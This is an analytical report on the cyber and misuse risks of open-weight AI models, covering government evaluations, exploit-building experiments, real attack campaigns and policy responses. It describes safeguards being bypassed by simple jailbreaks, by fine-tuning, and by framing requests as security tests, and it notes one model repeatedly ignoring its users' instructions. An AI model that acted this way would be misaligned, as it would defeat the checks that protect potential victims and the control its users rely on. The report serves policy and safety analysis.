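The owner of a closed model can see customers' requests. If a customer uses the model to plan a break-in, the owner can refuse to answer, close the account and change the model for everybody the same day. A developer that has published its weights can do this only on its own service. It cannot see what people do with copies on other machines, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to download it. AISI, the British government's testing institute, says the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

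Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train those refusals away. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

Companies that host open-weight models have some of the control that developers lose by releasing the weights. A company that sells access to Kimi K3 by the token can screen requests and close accounts, as Anthropic can. Most users of very large open-weight models depend on such a company. But a blocked customer can move to a less careful host, or rent a server and run the model there.

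### What users and researchers gain

Public weights also let safety researchers study a model's internal calculations, modify it to see what changes, and repeat the experiment years later on the same version. Closed APIs rarely allow any of this. But even with the weights, nobody can work out from 2.8 trillion numbers how K3 will behave in every situation.

A bank or hospital can use a self-hosted model to look for flaws in its own software without sending code or patient records to another company. Self-hosting also means it doesn't depend on a single supplier. When a US government order kept Claude Fable 5 offline for most of June, Anthropic's customers had to use something else. An organisation running an open-weight model on its own server could keep using it.

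### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 it found that the best US model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading US models overall (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). By July the gap in hacking was smaller. CAISI (2026) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

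In the newest government evaluation of a Kimi model, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested K3 in July, before Moonshot published the weights. One test, ExploitBench, gave the model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code and measured how far it got towards a working attack. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

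| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target program, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |

K3 completed the attack only once, but that matters more than its average result because an attacker can try ten times. However, the simulated network was an easy target because no staff or software defended it, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. The testers conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems once somebody has given it access.

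The closed models' results don't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do, because the testers switched off their safeguards to measure their maximum capability. K3 attempted everything the testers asked, so an attacker may find it more useful than a stronger closed model that refuses.

Within three weeks, the K3 report was a poor guide to the models people would soon be able to download. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and scored just below them on ExploitBench. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security firms tested the model.

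Outside testers confirmed a large improvement but not parity. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the firm's best result for any open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a risk for its legitimate users too. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

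GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even before anyone modified the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and so has an interest in the comparison. But CAISI found similar weaknesses in the earlier GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allowed help with developing attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of US models.

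### Six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each

Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit Firefox flaws during the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a security fix and users receiving it. Firefox is open-source, so anyone can read a fix as soon as Mozilla adds it to the public code, and the fix gives an attacker a strong clue to the flaw it repairs.

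The model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack was a web page that stole a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. Each cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per attack, and its fastest attempt took 12. Epoch used hosted services, including Z.ai's own, and none of them refused or blocked the work. Epoch had described the work as a security exercise, but says its actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

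Epoch spent a total of more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and a realistic offline copy of the target, so a newcomer would probably need more than the $1,000 for a first success. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on a second, previously unknown flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Epoch reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. Epoch spent about another $100,000 on attempts to attack Chrome with GLM-5.3, all of which failed. The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because a stronger open-weight model or better instructions might succeed.

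### Testing the worst case before release

Most tests examine a model as its developer released it. For open weights, what the model could do after someone modified it to cause harm matters more. OpenAI tried to find this out before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at the company describe training versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and willing to help with both.

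Even these versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. They were at most slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the weights.

The design is good, but OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, chose the tests and set the danger level. The result also describes what a skilled team could achieve in mid-2025. Better tools may get more out of the same files in 2027, when OpenAI can no longer undo the release. The result applies only to gpt-oss, and newer open-weight models are far more capable. Not all developers publish such assessments. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety rules.

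### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can undo a refusal, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), working with the research group EleutherAI and AISI. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

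The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject than the others and did about as well on everything else. When the researchers trained them further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, the filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models whose developers had added safeguards only after training.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if it is in the prompt or if somebody connects the model to a search engine. The tested models were also tiny by current standards, and a model hundreds of times larger might work out some of the missing facts from related science. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens appears in a fairly small set of specialised documents. The skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it, which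 customers want models to have.

Moonshot tried something related when it reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before publishing the weights. In October, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) noted that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures yet. Outsiders now have the weights, so they can test whether the reduction was real and whether it lasts. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not affect GLM-5.3, which anyone can still download.

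### Harm compared with what?

A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability without showing that releasing it makes the world more dangerous. The added danger is called marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, the internet and earlier open models.

Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack. A hundred of them can do it with existing tools, and closed models with safeguards would help another 20. If a new open-weight model raises the number who can do it to 180, its marginal effect is 60 attackers, not 180. If those 60 could all have done it with last year's open-weight model, the marginal effect is zero.

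Closed models and, given enough time, human experts could already turn Firefox fixes into working attacks. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview did so for 8 of 18 fixes, but only selected organisations could use that model, and the company's public models came with safeguards. GLM-5.3 therefore added little for a government's hackers but a lot for somebody with a few thousand dollars and no special skills.

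It is much less certain how much harm follows, because attackers have other ways in. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, cite Verizon's figures for 2025, in which attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 20% of breaches, using stolen passwords and other credentials in 22%, and email phishing in 16%. A criminal who can buy a working password does not need a Firefox attack. Pesoli and colleagues also warn that an attack that works in a test is far from one that works reliably and unnoticed against a well-defended target. Brokers have offered up to $3 million for a reliable, stealthy attack on Chrome.

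Measuring a model's marginal risk against earlier open models can hide how risk accumulates across releases. In the example above, ten releases that each enabled 60 more attackers would together enable 600, but every developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open-weight models has this problem, although its comparison with o3 doesn't. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of these models existed, would show the accumulated risk but make it harder to attribute that risk to any single release.

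### The defenders' head start

Open-weight models trail closed models at hacking by several months, so people who defend software can use the stronger closed models first. AISI urges them to do so before open-weight models offer the same abilities without the same safeguards. Anthropic planned the release of Mythos Preview around this idea. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3's weights were released about five months after Project Glasswing was announced.

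Finding a flaw protects users only once a developer has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI has made finding flaws easy and moved the bottleneck to the work that follows, because people still have to confirm each report, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and release it. Mozilla has managed this unusually well. It fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April alone, and Mythos Preview had found 271 of those in the Firefox 150 release. A volunteer who maintains a small program in their spare time could not fix nearly that many.

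Users then have to install the fix. Companies often test an update first to avoid crashing their systems, and many updates require switching something off for a while, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Suppose defenders take one month to find a flaw, three to fix it and three more to install the fix everywhere. With a six-month lead, the last users to install it would be exposed for a month to anyone with the newest open-weight model. If installing took one month instead of three, they would have the fix a month before the lead ran out.

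The head start does not help with the patch gap, because every new fix opens a new gap. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly. But the changed code is public from the start, and GLM-5.3 needed little else. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which is still slower than a model that needs 12 to 48 hours. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes out of the public code until they are ready to ship them. They make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

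### Who can run a dangerous model

Hardware slows the spread of dangerous abilities less than the price of a server suggests, because criminals can rent a machine that runs K3 instead of buying one for a single attack. Renting a server with eight B300s for 48 hours cost about $4,200 at late-November prices. If one server could do the work in that time, an attacker would pay roughly four times what Epoch paid hosts for each Firefox attack, and no host would see the requests. The server's owner would know who had rented it, or at least whose credit card had paid, but would not normally know what the model was writing.

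A slow machine is an obstacle when an attacker has to exploit a flaw before an update fixes it. The home computer that ran a shrunken K3 at four tokens per second would need 300 hours for a job that takes 12 hours at 100 tokens per second. By then, Firefox would have shipped at least one new version. The delay would hardly matter for flaws that go unfixed for months, such as those in old office equipment.

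Smaller models are also improving. Z.ai has released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a 320-billion-parameter version, under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In four-bit form it would take up about 160 gigabytes, a ninth of what K3's parameters need, so three small desktop AI computers could hold it. It is probably less capable at hacking than the full model. If the one-year lag that Epoch AI found for gaming PCs also held for hacking, then by about spring 2027 a gaming PC could do what Mythos Preview did. It may well take longer, because open-weight models lag further behind at hacking than at most other things. Either way, the cost of hardware gives defenders some extra months against the poorest attackers, but almost none against those who can rent it.

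### Closed models also fail

Supporters of open weights reply that closed models are less safe than they look. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the strongest safeguards took its experts many hours to bypass. Anthropic's comparison with GLM-5.3 covered simple techniques, so it provides little evidence about what a determined expert could do. If somebody stole a closed model's weights, the result would be much like an open release, except that defenders might not know about the theft.

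The owner of a closed model also decides who can use it for defense. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and an invitation-only scheme tends to miss people like the volunteer with the small program. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai, when it launched GLM-5.3, argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. That argument helps Z.ai sell its model, but Pesoli and colleagues agree that defenders can't safely let a few providers control the price of tools, access to them and the ability to check how they work, though they think frontier models matter as well.

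Still, only a closed developer can repair a flaw in its safeguards for every customer at once. Control over access also lets a developer give defenders a head start. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers and defenders would have received them on the same day. Z.ai took a smaller version of this precaution when it delayed GLM-5.3's release by two weeks. That gave a few security firms time to examine the model, but two weeks is too short for most organisations to find many flaws, repair them and install the fixes.

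## What reports of misuse show

By the summer of 2026, attackers were using open-weight models in real break-ins. Later that year, users of the most prominent AI hacking tool mostly chose cheap DeepSeek models, although anyone could download GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking. Public reports leave little doubt that open-weight models are part of the recent rise in cyberattacks. It is much less clear that the attacks depended on open weights, or that withholding the weights would have prevented them.

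### The British and American warnings

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers were using agentic frameworks, programs that let a language model use hacking tools to carry out an attack step by step. Security teams normally use these programs to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that attacks have become cheaper because attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models without the owners' permission, so those models may well be closed. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used each source.

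The agency called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. They exploited familiar weaknesses, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. But attackers can now use agents that search tirelessly and can find in minutes a forgotten access key that people might have overlooked for years. The attacks also generate a lot of suspicious traffic, which makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future frameworks may generate less.

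The framework that worried the NCSC most was ARTEX, which a Chinese security engineer published in July 2026 for authorised testing. On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about it, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Criminals and government-backed groups had been using ARTEX since at least August, and in some attacks they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they compromised a backup service and tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. The FBI did not name the model used in either campaign.

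A second American warning came from the FBI on 5 December, titled *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October, and that ARTEX was one example of a broader shift. It named no victims or culprits, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The next day, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that officials had tied ARTEX to breaches at the CIA and FBI.

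The December warning does not name an AI model, so it is evidence that automated attacks are spreading, but not that they use open-weight models. Calling ARTEX an "open-source" AI tool can mislead, because "open-source" refers to the framework's code. ARTEX contains no model of its own, so users connect it to a provider of their choice. The FBI's list of compatible models includes Claude and GPT as well as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi.

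ARTEX has also attracted suspicion for things it may have had nothing to do with. The FBI issued its first alert during the string of technology outages in mid-November, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported at the time that officials had not linked any of the outages to ARTEX.

### Which models the attackers used

The FBI's November alert has the most direct evidence on attackers' preferences. Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI said this was because the models were capable enough and fairly cheap, and showed no noticeable safeguards when the user described the work as a security test.

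The best-documented case is a spying campaign by a group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China. According to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), the group used DeepSeek and a second commercial model, sold by subscription, that CrowdStrike could not identify. From 17 October the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine of them, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). A human operator directed the AI agents throughout.

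In one intrusion, the agents that planned the work read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the average prices US companies pay, by Menlo's figures, this would cost about $180 with open models and $980 with closed ones. A government can easily afford either, but most attempts fail, and a criminal has to pay for the failures too. If an attacker used that many tokens on each of 200 targets and succeeded against nine, each success would cost about $4,000 with open models and $22,000 with closed ones. Many failed attempts would probably end sooner and cost less, but the example shows why attackers who try many targets would prefer a cheap model.

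Attackers also combine open and closed models. In June 2026 the security firm Hunt.io found a campaign against government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, and against financial firms on three continents. The attackers used both Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro to adapt attack code and create phishing pages, among other things, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). A month later, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia.

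### Misuse of closed services

Since 2024 OpenAI has repeatedly reported banning accounts behind covert influence campaigns, including Russian and Iranian ones. In August 2024 it banned ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian operation had used to write social media comments and articles for websites posing as news outlets. OpenAI found little sign that real people had shared or discussed the material.

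OpenAI could examine these campaigns and close the operators' accounts because the operators had sent their requests through its service. But by then the Iranian operators had published some of their material. They could also switch to an open-weight model, since writing a plausible news article takes far less ability than the tasks on which closed models still lead.

A closed developer's records are less useful when an attacker uses somebody else's account. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found groups that stole the keys companies use to pay for AI models, then used them to pay for agents that looked for more keys. The model's owner would see the requests, but they would appear to come from a paying customer. Some thieves send enough requests to be noticed. CrowdStrike's yearly threat hunting report (2026) mentions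 a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. A thief who sent a few hundred a day would be harder to notice.

### Why public cases can't be counted up

Investigators identified the models in these cases in very different ways.

| Case | Models named | How the models came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian influence campaign, August 2024 | ChatGPT | OpenAI's own records |
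| Attacks on Asian governments and financial firms, June 2026 | Claude Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Logs on 13 of the attackers' servers |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | DeepSeek, one unidentified | A control server that the attackers left exposed |

Only OpenAI could find misuse by searching its own records. The other two discoveries depended on the attackers' files. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) explains that Vapor Panda's server intermittently exposed the agents' transcripts, which CrowdStrike recovered. If the group had secured the server, its victims might still have noticed the break-ins, but investigators would not have had those transcripts to identify the model issuing the commands.

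Companies that host open-weight models also see users' requests, and could publish reports like OpenAI's. But when attackers run a model on their own servers, only they have a record of the requests, so a count of public cases will understate the misuse of self-hosted models, possibly by a great deal. Suppose 1,000 groups misuse closed services and another 1,000 misuse self-hosted models. If closed developers catch and report 20% of the groups using their services, and investigators identify the model used by 2% of the self-hosting groups, the public record will contain 200 closed cases and 20 open ones. A reader might conclude that criminals prefer closed models by ten to one, even though equal numbers of groups misuse each.

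Counting hacking tools from the outside has similar limits. Lake (2026) reports in *ARTEX* that the security company Censys found 1,465 machines with ARTEX installations exposed to the internet. The FBI later put the number at more than 1,600 and said the true total was probably much higher, because outsiders can't see installations behind firewalls. But some of the visible ones may belong to people testing their own systems.

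The FBI's finding about DeepSeek could also be biased. If investigators mostly examined installations that attackers had failed to hide, the sample would overrepresent careless attackers, who may be more likely to choose a model that is cheap and easy to use. Skilled groups may prefer other models or run DeepSeek on their own hardware.

### Sexual images made without consent

The evidence that open weights themselves enable harm is stronger for image models than for language models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable image models on two large model-sharing sites that had been adapted to depict a particular real person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of these models, and many of the models' descriptions indicated that they were meant for making intimate images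 without consent. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

Nearly anyone with a good gaming PC can make such a model with as few as 20 photographs of the person and about 15 minutes of fine-tuning. The study counted models and downloads, not images or victims, so its figures don't measure how many people were harmed. Most downloads may have produced nothing illegal, but a single download can produce thousands of images.

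### Would closing the models have prevented the harm?

Misuse reports firmly support the claim that wrongdoers used open models. People also cite them to argue that open models made the harm possible and that closing the models would have prevented it, but the reports don't firmly support either claim. The FBI, CrowdStrike and Hunt.io each found attackers using open-weight models. CrowdStrike and Hunt.io have security products to sell, and no victim or government had confirmed CrowdStrike's account when Bot Mutiny wrote about it, but both companies' evidence comes from the attackers' own files.

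The evidence that open models made these cyberattacks possible is much weaker. Vapor Panda has been active since at least 2021, well before capable open-weight models existed. It also used a second model, which may have been closed, and the attackers Hunt.io found had access to Claude. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness exploited in the attacks it examined.

More plausibly, cheap models increased the number of attacks. CrowdStrike argues that ARTEX lets a small team pursue more targets than it could by hand, without changing what the team is trying to do. According to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. However, that comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as new orders from Beijing, or the effect of open models from that of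 closed ones.

The sexual images are more closely linked to open weights. Fine-tuning a model on photographs of one person and sharing it with strangers is easy only when people can download the weights. Some users could have made similar images with a closed service with weak safeguards, but the thousands of specialised models could hardly exist without open weights.

Closing the models would have prevented the attacks only if the attackers had no good substitute. The reports suggest they had several, including illicit resellers, stolen keys and ordinary subscriptions to closed services. Many attackers may not have downloaded any weights. ARTEX connects to outside providers, so the simplest way to use DeepSeek with it is to pay by the token. A closed DeepSeek model with the same low price and weak safeguards would have worked just as well for an attacker who did that.

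Hosts could also reduce misuse by screening requests, since the attackers seem to have chosen models that were cheap and willing to help. Attackers whose requests were blocked could run the model on a rented server, but that takes more money and skill, and the FBI's warning is partly about people with little technical expertise.

Withdrawing a model after release would do very little. ARTEX's developer took down the original code on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version continued to circulate, and Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days later. People copy model weights just as freely, even though the files are larger.

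Nobody has copies of future models yet, so keeping them closed could stop attackers from getting the next improvement in hacking ability unless they pay for it or steal it. Past misuse is weak evidence of how much harm that would prevent. The attacks in the British warning exploited familiar weaknesses and were much simpler than the Firefox attacks that Epoch AI's researchers built with GLM-5.3. If criminals are already building attacks like the Firefox ones on their own servers, investigators may see the damage without ever learning which model was used.

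## What governments have decided about open weights

By early December 2026, none of the three powers with the most influence over AI had banned developers from publishing weights. The United States tests the strongest closed American models before release, if their owners agree, but not open-weight ones. The European Union excuses open-source developers from some paperwork until a model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. China encourages developers to publish weights. The American measures most likely to affect future open-weight models are restrictions on the chips that Chinese developers use to train them.

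### A voluntary test and a sudden order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Developers could then volunteer models above a certain threshold for government review before release. The order forbids agencies from turning this review into a mandatory licence, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*.

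Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to impose a licence requirement anyway. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

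The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration, which found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders judge.

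The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, nearly three weeks after it had become unavailable. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

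### The July argument over Chinese models

Kimi K3's launch in mid-July revived an older plan to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, lists the options officials had considered. They could put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign organisations, or issue security warnings. They could also make American companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability if something went wrong. Officials worried about innovation had blocked earlier versions of these ideas, but several of those officials had since left.

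On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese developers of stealing from closed American models. He raised the possibility of sanctions and of making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, took the opposite side, writing that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

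Two days later 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They admit that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they ask the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to punish unlawful copying of closed models without outlawing distillation in general. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

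Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Commercial interest explains many of the positions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and signatories such as Fireworks and Baseten make money by hosting open-weight ones. OpenAI's signature is more surprising after its warnings that week, but it publishes small open-weight models itself, and the letter doesn't commit it to opposing any particular rule.

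Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days that the company had never asked for a ban. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He is more worried that an authoritarian government will build the strongest models, whether or not it publishes them. He therefore wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

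Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders. A capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. His argument holds for biology, but not necessarily for software, where defenders can sometimes fix a flaw in a day. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since limits on chips and distillation would slow its cheapest competitors, although mandatory testing would also apply to its own models.

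### Which open models the August framework exempts

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies the testing framework that the June order had called for. News reports differed on what it exempted. The Wall Street Journal reported that open models made by American companies were exempt (Ramkumar (2026), *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Politico reported that the exemption covered open-weight models in general (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The Chinese news site Guancha relayed a Bloomberg report that officials told the companies at the meeting that Chinese open-weight models would not need testing.

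These accounts are compatible. According to Ramkumar's sources, the framework applies only to closed American models that are state-of-the-art at hacking. It therefore exempts both American and Chinese open-weight models. But the government has not published the framework, and all three reports rely on anonymous sources. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua adds that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jump.

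The exemption changes little for Chinese models. The US government can't compel Moonshot or Z.ai to submit anything, and its testers can examine a Chinese model without permission once the weights are public. They tested K3 before its weights were public, while Moonshot was selling it only as a service.

The exemption matters more for American developers. A company with a very strong model can avoid the review by publishing the weights, which is the one kind of release it can't undo. An article in Tech Policy Press accepts that banning open models would be a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. According to Guancha, the administration's reply is that rules would be out of date within 48 hours of being finished. That objection applies to detailed rules for any model, so it doesn't justify treating open ones differently.

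### From distillation to chips

On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put the companies on the Entity List, though many people had expected it to, and had not issued a general policy on distillation. In October Anthropic acted on its own and stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, a technique that can help them extract the model's reasoning.

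The US government took its strongest step on 16 November, with a Commerce Department rule on chips. Chinese companies can't buy the most advanced American accelerators, but they could rent them in other countries. The rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and several other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). It also requires extra licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes developers under pressure from both the rule and the American laboratories' defences.

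American businesses could still download and use Chinese weights at the start of December. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group representing their suppliers, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their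 models' unintended actions against other people.

Since nobody can recall published weights, a regulator would have to block an open-weight model before its release. Schiff's approval requirement would allow that, at least for American developers. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could also catch a problem early, though most of that proposal wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

The definition of "frontier" could matter as much as these powers. If a law covered only models close to the best available, open-weight models that stayed six months behind would always be exempt, even after they passed the level at which regulators had judged an earlier closed model dangerous. A law with a fixed threshold of ability would eventually cover open-weight models too, but also more and more small developers as training became cheaper. Any of the bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January, when its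 term ends, will have to be reintroduced under the new Democratic majorities.

### Europe's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever they are based. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model presents a "systemic risk".

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
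|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | yes | no | yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | yes | no | yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | yes | yes | yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | yes | yes | yes |
| Test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | no | no | yes |

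To qualify for the exemption, a model needs a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, as well as published weights. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences with special terms for large users. K3 probably doesn't qualify, because its licence has such terms for large hosts. A model under the MIT licence, such as GLM-5.3 Flash, could qualify.

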